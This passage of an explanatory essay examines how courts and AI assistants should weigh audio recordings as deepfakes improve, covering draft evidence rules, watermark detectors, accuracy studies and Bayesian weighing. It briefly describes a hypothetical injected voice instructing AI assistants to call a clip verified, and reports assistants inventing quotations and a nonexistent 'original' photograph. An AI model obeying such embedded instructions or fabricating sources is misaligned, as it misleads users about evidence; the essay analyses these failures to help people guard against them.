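Neither rule is in force. The federal advisory committee on evidence took comments on Rule 707 from August 2025 to February 2026. On that schedule, the rule could not take effect before December 2027, because it still needs approval from several bodies, including the Supreme Court. The committee also drafted Rule 901(c) but, as of 2025, was holding it in reserve until deepfakes became a bigger problem in court. Waiting does harm if false denials reach courts before deepfakes do. Maura Grossman, a researcher at the University of Waterloo, told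 Runyon that she expected courts to see the liar's dividend "sooner than the deepfakes".

### Should a claim of fakery need evidence?

Grossman suggests that courts could require parties to support a claim that evidence is fake. The main argument for this is that a party can say "that could be AI" in a few seconds, but answering it may take an examiner, the original device and a hearing. If the claim alone triggered an inquiry, a party could make it against every recording in a case and wear down an opponent with less money. Jurors who heard it often enough might also start to doubt recordings that nobody had reason to question.

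The objection is that the victim of a faked recording may have no evidence to offer at the start. The forger has the original files, while the victim may have only a compressed copy. In the Pikesville case, the evidence that identified Darien came from a subpoena to Google and from his phone, and Eiswert could not have obtained either by himself. An expert might have spotted the edits, but many people in a custody dispute or an eviction can't pay for one. Federal courts can fund experts for criminal defendants who can't afford them, but people in ordinary civil cases have no general right to that help.

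How serious this objection is depends on what counts as evidence. If the rule required an expert report, it would shut out many honest people. A rule that could be met with a detailed sworn statement would be much fairer. Eiswert could have sworn that the conversation never happened, and the vice principal could have supported him. A liar could also swear falsely, but would risk a perjury charge, and a specific lie is easier to check than a general remark about AI. In the 2026 phone-call case described earlier, the judge held it against Burnley that he declined to deny under oath that the voice was his.

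Courts can also make the dispute cheaper. A judge could order the other side to hand over the original file before deciding whether anyone needs an expert. Grossman suggests asking whether the original copy or device is missing without a plausible explanation, which a litigant without a lawyer could also ask. This question needs some care, because an honest witness in danger may also have got rid of the phone. Federal judges can appoint a neutral expert, but in most civil cases the parties have to pay, in shares the judge sets.

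Poorer people could also lose at the second step of Rule 901(c). Suppose a tenant secretly records a landlord's threats, and the landlord hires an examiner who finds something odd in the compressed file. The landlord has met the first requirement, so the tenant must persuade the judge that the recording is authentic. Her testimony that she made it is evidence, but she may have no expert to explain that her phone's noise reduction caused the oddity.

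## How AI assistants handle recordings and sources today

An AI assistant can ask for an original file but cannot order someone to hand it over, as a judge can. It usually answers from whatever the user uploads or a web search returns, which is often a written description of the recording. Developers have published little about how their assistants should weigh this material. In tests, language models have favoured claims from institutions over claims from individuals. Assistants have also made frequent mistakes about their sources, and some have described fakes as authentic.

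### From the recorder to the assistant

In the earlier example, a reporter recorded a 40-minute council meeting with an app that signs its files. Suppose a councillor said at the meeting, "I'd close the library if the county paid for a new one," and a week later a resident asks an assistant whether the councillor wants to close the library.

The original file would help most, because it has the whole discussion and a signed manifest, but the reporter has it and the resident almost certainly doesn't. The reporter's two-minute clip still has the remark and a signed history, but it leaves out the discussion that led up to the remark. If the resident saves the clip from a social network, the platform may already have compressed the sound and discarded the manifest. Somebody may also have cut the clip again, just after the word "library".

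Uploading a signed file may not be enough either. A model that accepts audio works from numbers that represent the sound, and the manifest is a separate part of the file. The model can't take the manifest into account unless the product checks it and gives the model the result.

Often the assistant gets no sound. It may find a video of the meeting but read only the title, description and automatic captions. Captions leave out tone of voice and pauses, which people argued about in Biden's interview with Robert Hur. Speech-recognition software also sometimes adds sentences nobody spoke. Captions may not name the speakers, so an assistant could attribute the remark to the wrong councillor.

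A news report is further from the original audio, since the reporter chooses which words to quote and may paraphrase the rest. It can also add what the recording lacks, such as the councillor's explanation or confirmation from someone else in the room. But if the search tool returns only the headline and a few lines, the condition about the county paying may be missing.

An assistant can at least tell the user whether it has a recording or only a report of what was said. "A local paper quotes her as saying this" is a weaker claim than "she says this in the recording", and an assistant that has read only the paper shouldn't make the stronger claim.

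### Whom to obey and what to believe

Many of the rules developers publish about sources concern instructions. Suppose someone had added a voice to the council clip telling any AI assistant to describe the recording as verified. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its assistant Claude to behave, covers this case. Claude takes instructions from Anthropic, from businesses that build products on the model, and from users. It should treat any instructions inside documents, search results and tool outputs as information rather than as commands.

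OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, has a similar arrangement. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" that determines which instructions apply when they conflict. The 2024 Model Spec, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, assumed that attachments, tool outputs and "multimodal data", which would include an audio clip, contained untrusted data. The 2025 version put untrusted text at the lowest authority level, below the user, according to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

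When a text is "untrusted", the assistant shouldn't follow instructions in it, but the text may still be true. An Associated Press fact-check that turns up in a search is untrusted, and it may be the best evidence available. The user has more authority over the task but may know less about the facts. During the Talarico rumour, for example, an assistant that confused authority with reliability would have believed a user who uploaded the phone call over the hospital's denial, because the denial was only a search result.

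Anthropic asks Claude to use good judgment about what to believe. Claude might reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should be sceptical of content from low-quality or unreliable websites. This is closer to judging each item by its history than to applying a fixed ranking. However, both examples concern sources with a known record, so they don't help much with an anonymous clip. Anthropic also asks Claude to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic. That rule was written for a different purpose but may be more relevant here, because the same caution would suit a recording attributed to a famous person without supporting evidence.

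OpenAI's summary of the Model Spec lists "Seek the truth together" as a separate principle from the chain of command, and compares the model to a human assistant of high integrity. In its 2025 prompts, xAI told Grok to assume that media sources were biased, a far more specific instruction about what to believe.

Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* offers advice for people who use its Gemini assistant to check media. The suggestions include looking for garbled text, odd hands and inconsistent shadows, and searching for earlier copies of a picture, but none of these works on sound. The page also recommends checking the original file's metadata, which can work for a recording, but the resident who saved the council clip from a social network doesn't have the original.

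### Which sources models prefer

A model can prefer some sources over others even if no published rule mentions that preference. Researchers can measure the preference by giving the model two conflicting claims and varying the source named beside each. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) did this with governments, newspapers, social media users and other individuals.

All the models preferred a claim with a source to one without. When both claims had sources, the models favoured governments over newspapers and newspapers over individuals. They also favoured governments over individuals in direct comparisons. Among sources of the same type, they favoured the more popular ones.

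These preferences are close to a policy of putting curated records first and share its strengths and weaknesses. They would have favoured the fact-checks of the Talarico rumour, but also the Minneapolis police statement about George Floyd.

Liars can also exploit the preference for named sources. A model that accepted Nick Sortor's description of the Talarico call would have treated a false rumour as a statement from a hospital, so an assistant needs to check whether the named source made the statement.

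The experiment is only indirect evidence about recordings, because none of its sources was a recording. It tested the effect of attaching a name to a piece of text, and a model might respond differently to a transcript labelled as coming from a recording. In the main comparisons, the models also had to choose between two sources, whereas a real assistant can tell the user that the sources disagree and explain which one was in a position to know.

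### How often news answers mislead

The largest study of how assistants use news sources comes from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC. According to the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion to the study, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries evaluated more than 3,000 answers in June and July 2025. Each broadcaster asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions, and some added questions about local news. The evaluators looked for "significant issues", problems that could materially mislead a user.

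EBU (2025) found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers from four AI assistants. It reports serious sourcing problems in 31% of answers and major accuracy problems in 20%. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. Without Gemini, the overall rate would be roughly 35%, assuming each assistant gave about the same number of answers.

The errors included invented and altered quotations, which are especially harmful when someone is asking what a person said. Small changes in wording can matter too. ChatGPT said the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked experience, when its source suggested he lacked preparation. It also named Francis as the current pope after his death, though the source it cited had the right name. Copilot reported a 2023 article correctly but still got NATO's membership wrong, because Sweden had joined after the article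 was published. Checking that a source supports an answer would catch the errors about Bardella and the pope, but not the one about NATO.

One of the 30 questions was whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. Musk had made the gesture in public and on camera, so the dispute was about what it meant, and even proving the video authentic wouldn't have settled it. In its answer to Georgia's public broadcaster, Perplexity wrote that the broadcaster's website had no information about Musk making the salute and concluded that, according to the site, he hadn't made it. The evaluator pointed out that a lack of coverage isn't a denial. An assistant could make the same mistake with a secret recording by treating the lack of news reports as evidence that the conversation never happened.

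The broadcasters had an interest in the results, because they compete with assistants for readers and were judging how assistants used journalism, including their own. Other evaluators might have defined "significant issue" differently, but many of the examples, such as the wrong pope, don't depend on the definition.

### Have newer assistants improved?

The assistants' answers in the EBU study are well over a year old, and developers have since replaced the models that produced them, so the study is arguably weak evidence about today's assistants. Its results showed some improvement over an earlier BBC test, although the EBU cautions that the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. No 2026 repeat appears to have been published.

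More recently, the journalist Matt Novak has been asking chatbots about fake pictures. In September 2026, one circulated that appeared to show Musk balancing silverware on his finger at a White House state dinner for Xi Jinping. Novak (2026), in *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, reports that Grok called it authentic, while Microsoft Copilot said there wasn't enough evidence either way. Copilot's answer was less satisfying than a firm verdict, but it wouldn't have misled anyone about what was known.

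Novak also used Gemini to create a picture of Donald Trump, Ken Paxton and the McDonald's mascot Grimace on a golf course, then uploaded it to Gemini. The answer correctly stated that AI had generated or edited the picture, but also claimed that the original photograph, without Grimace, dated from March 2024 and showed Trump and Paxton at Trump's golf club in Florida. A user who believed this would have thought that only the mascot was fake. Novak could find no photograph matching that description, and when he asked for it, Gemini gave him a link about the two men shaking hands.

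This kind of error could do more damage with audio. Suppose someone cloned a councillor's voice, and an assistant correctly reported that the clip contained synthetic speech but invented an "original" conversation in which she had said most of it. The warning would make the fabricated conversation more believable. An assistant that claims an original exists should link to it and check that the link leads to the right recording.

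In a third test, Novak made a version of the picture with Grok and asked Grok about it from a different account. Grok correctly identified it as AI-generated but suggested Flux or Midjourney as the likely source, without mentioning Grok. So a chatbot can detect a fake but misidentify its source, even when the chatbot's own company made the tool.

Novak chose examples that made a good article, so they don't show how often current assistants fail. Because all three pictures were fake, they also can't show how often an assistant calls genuine media fake. The Reality Defender researchers found that general AI models have made that error with voices.

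Newer models probably make fewer careless mistakes, such as naming the wrong pope while citing an article that names the right one. But even a more capable model can't recover a manifest that a social network has deleted, or determine what happened in the 38 minutes that the reporter cut unless someone supplies the rest of the recording.

### Checks built into assistants

Developers have begun to give assistants tools that look for provenance signals, so the model doesn't have to rely on its own impression. The most widely used signal is SynthID, a family of watermarks from Google DeepMind. In audio, the watermark is part of the sound's frequencies (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). Google reports that it had marked 60,000 years of audio by May 2026.

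Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* states that users can upload audio to Gemini, Search or Chrome and ask whether Google's AI created or altered it. Gemini also reads Content Credentials. In October 2026 Google opened a separate website, SynthID Detector, to the public, as Kohli (2026) announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. OpenAI has its own checking website and a checking service that developers can build into their products. The table shows how each tool treats a sound file.

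| Tool | What it looks for in audio | Whose AI output it recognises | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini app | SynthID and Content Credentials | Google's, by watermark | Files up to 100 MB and under an hour, about ten audio checks a day |
| SynthID Detector | SynthID | Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, with Apple to follow | Users must sign in, and the terms ban bulk checks by software |
| OpenAI's service for developers | SynthID | OpenAI's | Files up to 50 MiB and 60 seconds |

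These differences can produce contradictory results for the same file. SynthID Detector should find the watermark in a fake voice message made with an OpenAI tool, provided the watermark has survived. According to Google's help page, Gemini recognises only content from Google's own tools, so it would miss the same message. Novak describes Gemini's coverage more broadly, and the help page may be out of date. Even so, users can't assume that two SynthID checks cover the same content.

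Many voice clones would pass all three checks. At launch, SynthID Detector did not cover ElevenLabs, a commercial cloning service, or Alibaba, whose Qwen Team gives away its models. The EBU also warns in an overview for journalists that some people offer tools they claim can remove SynthID watermarks.

The council recording would also be too large for Gemini. A 40-minute WAV file at CD quality, even with a single channel, takes up about 210 MB, more than twice Gemini's limit. Ordinary software could convert it to a smaller format, but the converted file would no longer match the signed hash. The two-minute clip is small enough for Gemini, which can read its credentials if the products that signed it are on C2PA's list of conforming products and use a recent version of the standard. Gemini can't retrieve credentials stored outside the file, so durable credentials that are recovered through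 a watermark won't help.

Somebody would have to cut the clip to a minute or less before OpenAI's service would accept it. According to OpenAI's *Content provenance*, the service checks audio only for SynthID and reads Content Credentials only in images, so it would miss the reporter's signature. A genuine, properly signed recording would look the same as an unsigned one.

### How to read the results

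A positive result is strong evidence that one of the covered tools processed the file, though Google acknowledges rare false alarms. The result doesn't show that the words are invented. OpenAI says its signals don't show whether a tool generated the content or only edited it, or how much the tool changed. A genuine recording that someone cleaned up with AI could therefore test positive.

Google's tools reduce this problem by identifying which parts of a recording have the watermark. In the sample answer from Google's announcement of video checks, Gemini reports SynthID in the audio between 10 and 20 seconds. A user could then check whether the disputed words fall in that range. But Google also says Gemini combines the watermark check with "its own reasoning", so a reliable test result and a guess can appear in the same answer. Novak's golf-course picture shows how badly this can go wrong.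 An assistant should say which part of its answer came from the test.

Negative results are easier to misread, and their wording varies. Google's help page states that if Gemini finds no watermark, Google's AI didn't create or edit the picture or video, though another company's might have. This is too strong, because a watermark may become undetectable after many alterations, according to the same page. The SynthID Detector website used more cautious wording when Novak uploaded the Grok picture. It reported that it was "unlikely that this media was made with AI from a SynthID partner", and that the picture might have come from another organisation or predate a partner's use of the watermark.

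OpenAI tells developers to treat a negative result as an "absence of detected evidence", not as proof that a person made the content. It warns that compression or editing may have damaged the watermark, that an audio clip may be too short, and that the tool doesn't cover other companies' models. OpenAI's wording is the best of the three for an assistant to pass on, because it doesn't overstate how thorough the search was.

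It is unclear how often the watermarks survive in audio. Rijo found no accuracy figures in the SynthID Detector's documentation. DeepMind researchers reported that SynthID-O, a version for images, detected 99.72% of watermarked images after the worst alterations they tried, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. That was the company's own test, and the result can't be applied to a compressed voice message.

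Even an excellent watermark is of little help to users when most forgers don't use tools that add it. Suppose three in ten fake voice clips come from tools whose watermark a checker recognises, and the mark survives in eight out of ten of those. The checker will find 24% of the fakes. If a clip was equally likely to be real or fake before the test, a negative result lowers the chance that it is fake only from 50% to about 43%. The drop is probably smaller for clips meant to deceive, because a forger can choose a tool that adds no watermark.

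## How an assistant's evidence hierarchy should change as fakes improve

An assistant can weigh any evidence, including the recording itself, the same way it weighs a missing watermark, by asking how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. When convincing fakes were rare, a recording was stronger evidence than the word of most witnesses. As fakes improve, an anonymous recording becomes weaker evidence while witness testimony stays about as strong as before, so at some point the assistant should rank the testimony above the recording.

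### How much a clip should change belief

Suppose an anonymous account posts a clip in which a mayor seems to admit taking a bribe. Before hearing it, the assistant thinks there is a 5% chance that she said such a thing. This starting estimate is called the prior. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, is simplest when written in odds:

odds after the clip = odds before the clip × likelihood ratio

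The likelihood ratio is the chance that such a clip surfaces if she said the words, divided by the chance that it surfaces if she didn't. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper on false positives that AI produces in science, bases the value of evidence on this ratio.

These numbers are only illustrative. A 5% prior is odds of 1 to 19. Most conversations aren't recorded, so suppose a genuine clip would surface 10% of the time if the mayor said the words, and a fake would surface 0.1% of the time if she didn't. The likelihood ratio is 10 divided by 0.1, or 100, which raises the odds to 100 to 19 and the probability that she said it to 84%.

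If cloning software gets better and more people use it, a fake might surface 2% of the time. The ratio then falls to 5, the odds become 5 to 19, and belief rises only to 21%. If a fake would surface 10% of the time, the ratio is 1 and belief stays at 5%. The clip could be genuine and sound exactly the same in all three cases. These numbers illustrate Fallis's account of easy fakes.

The relevant rate includes only fakes that would get past the checks the assistant has already made. If forgers would fake 4% of such admissions and the assistant could spot half of the fakes immediately, the rate would be 2%. So the rate can rise because people make more fakes or better ones.

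### What other evidence adds

The table starts from the 2% case, where belief is 21%, and adds one piece of evidence at a time. The ratios are again illustrative.

| New evidence | Likelihood ratio | Belief that she said it |
|---|---|---|
| A detector calls the clip genuine | 3 | 44% |
| An independent witness confirms the words | 20 | 84% |
| A news report only repeats the clip | 1 | 21% |
| The mayor denies it | 0.8 | 17% |

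A likelihood ratio of 3 would suit a detector that passes 90% of genuine clips and 30% of fakes. Real error rates vary so much between collections of clips that the right figure could be much higher, or close to 1. In *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores*, Negroni, Wang and colleagues (2026) convert detectors' raw scores into likelihood ratios, but they warn that the results are unreliable if the calibration clips don't represent the ones under test.

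The witness has to have been in the room, because someone who only recognises the mayor's voice on the recording isn't independent of it. Professional voice comparison has the same problem. A forensic voice examiner compares a disputed recording with a known sample and reports a likelihood ratio for whether the same person is speaking. In *Same Speaker, Not Human*, Malinka, Firc and colleagues (2026) gave a practising Czech examiner four genuine recordings and four ElevenLabs clones. The genuine recordings got ratios from 3.1 to 388, and two of the clones fell within that range, at 14.9 and 32.7. The examiner didn't flag either as synthetic, despite instructions to consider the possibility.

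An assistant that mistook 32.7 for evidence of authenticity would raise its belief in the mayor's clip from 21% to about 90%. But the number measures resemblance to a speaker, and a good clone is supposed to resemble its target. The experiment had only four speakers and one examiner, so it shows that this can happen but not how often it happens in real cases. Malinka and colleagues recommend using a detector's score in a forensic opinion only after testing the detector under similar conditions, and otherwise reporting the recording's origin as inconclusive.

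The news report has a ratio of 1 because a careless outlet would repeat the clip whether or not it was genuine. The denial has a ratio of 0.8, assuming that a mayor who never said the words would always deny them and one who did would deny them 80% of the time. If false denials become more common, that ratio will move closer to 1. A detailed denial that somebody can check should count for more.

An assistant can multiply these ratios if the pieces of evidence are independent. The detector and the witness together would bring belief to 94%. But if two detectors were trained on similar fakes, the assistant shouldn't multiply by 3 twice, because they would probably miss the same clips.

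The ratios also show when the hierarchy should change. When fakes surface 0.1% of the time, the clip's ratio is 100 and the witness's is 20, so the clip ranks higher. The two are equal when the rate reaches 0.5%, and at 2% the witness's ratio is four times the clip's. Better fakes don't automatically make curated records more reliable, because a news story that relies on the clip loses value along with it. A story based on interviews with people who were there keeps most of its value.

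### Why some clips attract more fakes

The 2% figure can't apply to every recording because, as Harris noted, motive matters as well as technical ability. Hardly anyone would gain from faking a councillor's announcement of new library hours, but an opponent could gain a great deal from faking a candidate's confession a week before an election.

High stakes make fakes more likely, but they also make genuine recordings more likely to come out, which partly offsets the effect. Suppose a scandal doubles the chance that a genuine clip surfaces, from 10% to 20%, but multiplies the chance of a fake by twenty, from 0.1% to 2%. The ratio of genuine to fake falls from 100 to 10. An assistant that considered only the forger's motive would leave the chance of a genuine clip at 10%, get a ratio of 5, and trust the clip too little.

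Before lowering its trust in a recording, an assistant should ask who would gain from faking it, whether they could get a sample of the voice, and whether the timing leaves people little chance to check. It should also ask who would have had a reason to record and release a real one. If the assistant discounted all recordings equally, it would trust a library announcement too little and a confession too much.

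### When an assistant should repeat a claim

What the assistant should say depends on the harm each mistake would do, as well as the probability that the clip is genuine. Suppose that, on an arbitrary scale, telling users that the mayor said the words when she didn't does 10 units of harm, and dismissing a genuine clip does 5. If p is the chance that she said them, asserting the claim has an expected harm of 10 × (1 − p), and dismissing it has an expected harm of 5 × p. Asserting is better when p is above two-thirds. In general, the threshold is the harm of repeating a fake divided by the sum of the two harms.

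An assistant can also report the claim as unverified, but then the user doesn't get an answer and an innocent person remains under suspicion. Suppose we score this harm as 1 whether or not the clip is genuine. Asserting the claim is then better than calling it unverified only when 10 × (1 − p) is less than 1, so p must be above 90%. Dismissing it is better only when 5 × p is less than 1, so p must be below 20%. Between 20% and 90%, the assistant should call the claim unverified.

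*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes the same kind of rule for exams that AI models take. For example, a model could gain one point for a right answer, lose nine for a wrong one and get zero for "I don't know", so it should answer only when it is more than 90% confident. The mayor's case has the same threshold, because a correct assertion is 1 point better than "unverified" and a wrong one is 9 points worse.

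With these penalties, the claim is unverified given the clip alone (21%) or the clip and a witness (84%). Adding the detector (94%) would justify asserting it. A routine denial lowers belief in the clip alone from 21% to 17%, just enough for the assistant to dismiss it. That seems wrong because nearly everyone issues a denial, and it suggests that 5 is too low a penalty for dismissing a genuine recording of corruption. With a penalty of 10, the cutoff for dismissal falls to 10% and the denial no longer changes the answer.

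Negroni and colleagues explain that in court, the forensic examiner reports the strength of the evidence and the court sets the threshold. An assistant's developer could separate these roles by having the detection tool report a ratio and accounting for the consequences of errors elsewhere. The same ratio could then be enough for a harmless remark but not for a criminal accusation. Scots criminal law has a simpler safeguard. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) quotes a textbook's statement of the general principle that crucial facts need support from a second independent source.

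An assistant can use "unverified" as an excuse for saying nothing useful. Anthropic tells Claude that giving deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy is "epistemic cowardice". A good answer about the mayor would be specific: "An anonymous account posted a recording on Monday in which the mayor seems to admit taking a bribe. She denies saying it. The four news reports I found all rely on that clip, and I found no one from the meeting who confirms it. I don't know whether she said it. The full recording or an account from someone else at the meeting would help settle it."

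Even this answer repeats the allegation. It is appropriate for someone who asks about the clip, but the assistant shouldn't mention the clip to someone who asks when the mayor's office opens.

### Four policies, three recordings

With these costs, it is possible to compare the three policies set out earlier, along with a fourth that trusts only signed media. Consider three recordings:

- The anonymous leak is the mayor's clip, with a 21% chance that she said the words.
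- The signed recording is a reporter's file of a public meeting. Its credential is valid, nobody has written about it yet, and the chance that the words are real is 95%.
- The archive tape is a speech from the 1970s that a public archive has held and catalogued ever since, with a chance of 98%.

The table gives each policy's answer and its expected cost. A lower cost is better.

| Policy | Anonymous leak | Signed recording | Archive tape | Total |
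|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings first | Assert, 7.9 | Assert, 0.5 | Assert, 0.2 | 8.6 |
| Curated records first | Unverified, 1.0 | Unverified, 1.0 | Assert, 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Signed media only | Dismiss, 1.0 | Assert, 0.5 | Dismiss, 4.9 | 6.4 |
| Case-by-case weighing | Unverified, 1.0 | Assert, 0.5 | Assert, 0.2 | 1.7 |

The recordings-first policy does badly only because of the leak. If fakes surfaced 0.1% of the time, the leak would have an 84% chance of being real, and the policy's total would fall to 2.3, almost the same as the total for the curated-records-first policy.

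An assistant that trusts curated records first handles the tape well, because the archive's catalogue is itself a curated record. The weakness of this approach is that it leaves the signed recording unverified until somebody reports on it.

The policy of trusting only signed media fails on historical recordings. C2PA didn't exist in the 1970s, so an assistant following this policy would reject the tape that led to Nixon's resignation. An archive could sign its tapes now, since Young and colleagues note that people can add a signed history to existing media. But the signature would show only what the archive says about where the tape came from. A milder policy, which called unsigned recordings unverified, would have a total cost of 2.5, but an assistant following it still couldn't tell a student what Nixon said.

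Under this policy, assistants will also trust unsigned recordings less as signing spreads. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, calculate how likely an unsigned political recording is to be genuine if it has passed a detector. They assume that 30% of recordings in circulation are synthetic, and that the detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones. If no genuine recordings are signed, an unsigned one that passes is 96% likely to be genuine. If 90% of genuine recordings are signed, the figure drops to 69%.

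Darapaneni and colleagues see this drop as provenance working as intended, because it gives campaigns a reason to sign. That makes sense for a campaign with a press office, but not for a frightened witness who can't sign safely. The calculation holds only if nobody can forge a signed history, an assumption Nikon's camera has already undermined.

An archive tape's age has to come from the archive's records, because anyone can add hiss to a cloned voice. An assistant should treat a "lost tape" that someone posted yesterday as an anonymous leak.

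Case-by-case weighing necessarily has the lowest total because it picks the answer that adds least to the total at each probability, and the table assumes that the probabilities are right. Its total is only 0.5 lower than that of curated records first, while wrongly asserting the leak would add 6.9. If leaks and signed recordings were equally common, one such mistake in every 14 leaks would cancel the advantage. An assistant that can't investigate, or is bad at judging what it finds, would do better to fall back on curated records.

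### The inputs are guesses

Nobody has measured how often forgers fake a mayor's confession. The 5%, 10% and 2% in the example are guesses, and a formula can make them look more reliable than they are. An assistant that told a user there was "a 21% chance" that the mayor took a bribe would mislead the user.

Language models' estimates of their own reliability can also fail on unfamiliar material. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) describes a component trained to decide whether to release a model's answer or reply "I don't know". On a quiz dataset like the one used in training, the system answered 30.9% of questions with an error rate of 14.5%, compared with 20.2% and 23.0% for a simpler filter. On a second dataset, it scored worse than a system that never answered. The model was fairly small and couldn't search the web, so current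 assistants may do better, but a voice from a new generator is the kind of unfamiliar case in which such estimates fail.

But the assistant can often manage without a precise number. Suppose it knows only that a fake would surface between 0.5% and 5% of the time. Its belief in the mayor's clip should then be between 10% and 51%. The assistant can't tell whether to dismiss the clip or call it unverified, but even 51% is far too low to justify an assertion.

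An assistant can also work backwards from the threshold. To reach 90% confidence from the clip alone, the chance of a fake would have to be below about 0.06%, or below 0.3% with a prior of 20%. If the assistant can't believe that fakes are that rare in a case like this, it needs more evidence, whatever the exact rate is. A policy without numbers still relies on a guess, since always trusting recordings assumes that the fake rate is very low.

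### One mistake, many users

A popular assistant that falls for a fake could give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks, whereas a newspaper misleads its own readers and a rival may correct it. In 2021 Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan modelled this problem, which researchers call algorithmic monoculture. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their result, a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements, because the failures coincide.

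Sharing a rule doesn't necessarily mislead more people on average, but it can mislead them all at once. Suppose a million people ask about clips like the mayor's, and each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, about 100,000 people get a wrong answer. If every answer depends on the same judgement, there is a 10% chance that all million people do. The average is still 100,000, but if the shared judgement is wrong, few people are left to notice the error, and a false belief that widespread could decide an election.

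A larger audience doesn't by itself change the threshold, because it multiplies the harm from every kind of answer. The threshold should rise only if the harm from a false belief grows faster than the number of people who hold it. If that doubled the relative harm of repeating a fake from 10 to 20, the assistant would need 95% confidence instead of 90%.

Asking a second assistant may not help much, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, so better models may not fix this. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions.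 Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

Neither study used recordings, and *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) points out that whether models agree "too much" depends on the baseline researchers choose for independence. Still, shared errors are another reason to discount John Alle's claim that several AI systems had verified the Bass recording. Assistants may also pick up one another's mistakes. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) describes how AI systems could take in and spread what another has reported. An assistant could then find its own wrong answer in a search result that looks like corroboration.

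It is less certain how far such errors spread to people. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) warns that reliance on a few models could make people's beliefs more uniform, but treats this as an open empirical question. Spiro looked for the models' biases in the forecasts of a skilled online community after ChatGPT's launch and found no clear influence. But the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and skilled forecasters are probably less likely than most people to copy a chatbot.

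In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that monoculture is less dangerous than critics suppose. They write mainly about hiring, where using a single algorithm can make bias easier to find and correct. They accept that a varied set of algorithms can hold more information than a single algorithm of equal quality, and they suggest combining several into one system, though they doubt this is practical. For assistants, a combination would help only if its parts drew on different evidence, such as a synthetic audio detector, a search for earlier copies of the recording and a reporter's interview with a witness.

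Varying answers for variety's sake would be a poor remedy, because it would deliberately give some users a worse answer. Anthropic asks Claude to be mindful of its influence on so many people and to favour approaches that help them weigh evidence for themselves. In the mayor's case, that means telling users that all four reports rely on one clip, so they can notice if a fifth report has a new source.

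### Forgers learn the rules

Once forgers know which detector an assistant trusts, its "genuine" verdict will become weaker evidence, even though the software hasn't changed.

*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies this problem in general, with search engines as one example. A search engine ranks pages by their text, so site owners rewrite the text to rank higher. In one illustration from the paper, the engine starts by giving this data a weight of 1, and the weight settles at 0.7 as owners respond and the engine re-estimates. Committing to a weight of 0.6 would work better. Owners would have less reason to manipulate their pages, and the data would improve enough to justify a weight of 0.75. But the weight has to stay at 0.6, because raising it would bring the manipulation back.

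This suggests that an assistant should give evidence that is easy to fake slightly less weight than current data would justify, and keep to that lower weight. Detector verdicts on anonymous files and the number of accounts repeating a claim are obvious candidates. *Publication Design with Incentives in Mind* (2025) similarly finds that the best cutoff for publishing a result is higher when researchers can manipulate their findings.

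The discount also hurts honest people, because a genuine recording loses as much weight as a fake. A company may not want to apply it alone, because its assistant would seem less accurate day to day than a rival assistant that used the data fully. Frankel and Kartik expect competition to push decision-makers towards the higher weight, and suggest that government intervention could improve the result.

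Keeping the rules secret would slow forgers down, but users couldn't then see why an assistant had rejected their evidence. Secrecy may not last either, because forgers can work out the rules from repeated tests. Partly because of this kind of attack, Young and colleagues call for extra safeguards, such as multiple watermarks or unique keys, before companies open watermark detectors to the public. A developer could keep a detector's exact threshold private but publish the broader rule that a serious accusation needs independent support.

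That rule still works when forgers know about it. To evade it, a forger has to recruit a false witness or plant a second source, which takes more work than generating another clip and involves more people who might reveal the forgery. But a forger can also set the fake conversation on an evening when the target was at home with one other person, so that nobody else could confirm or contradict it. Many genuine secret recordings are made in similar circumstances, so an assistant may have to treat both as unverified.
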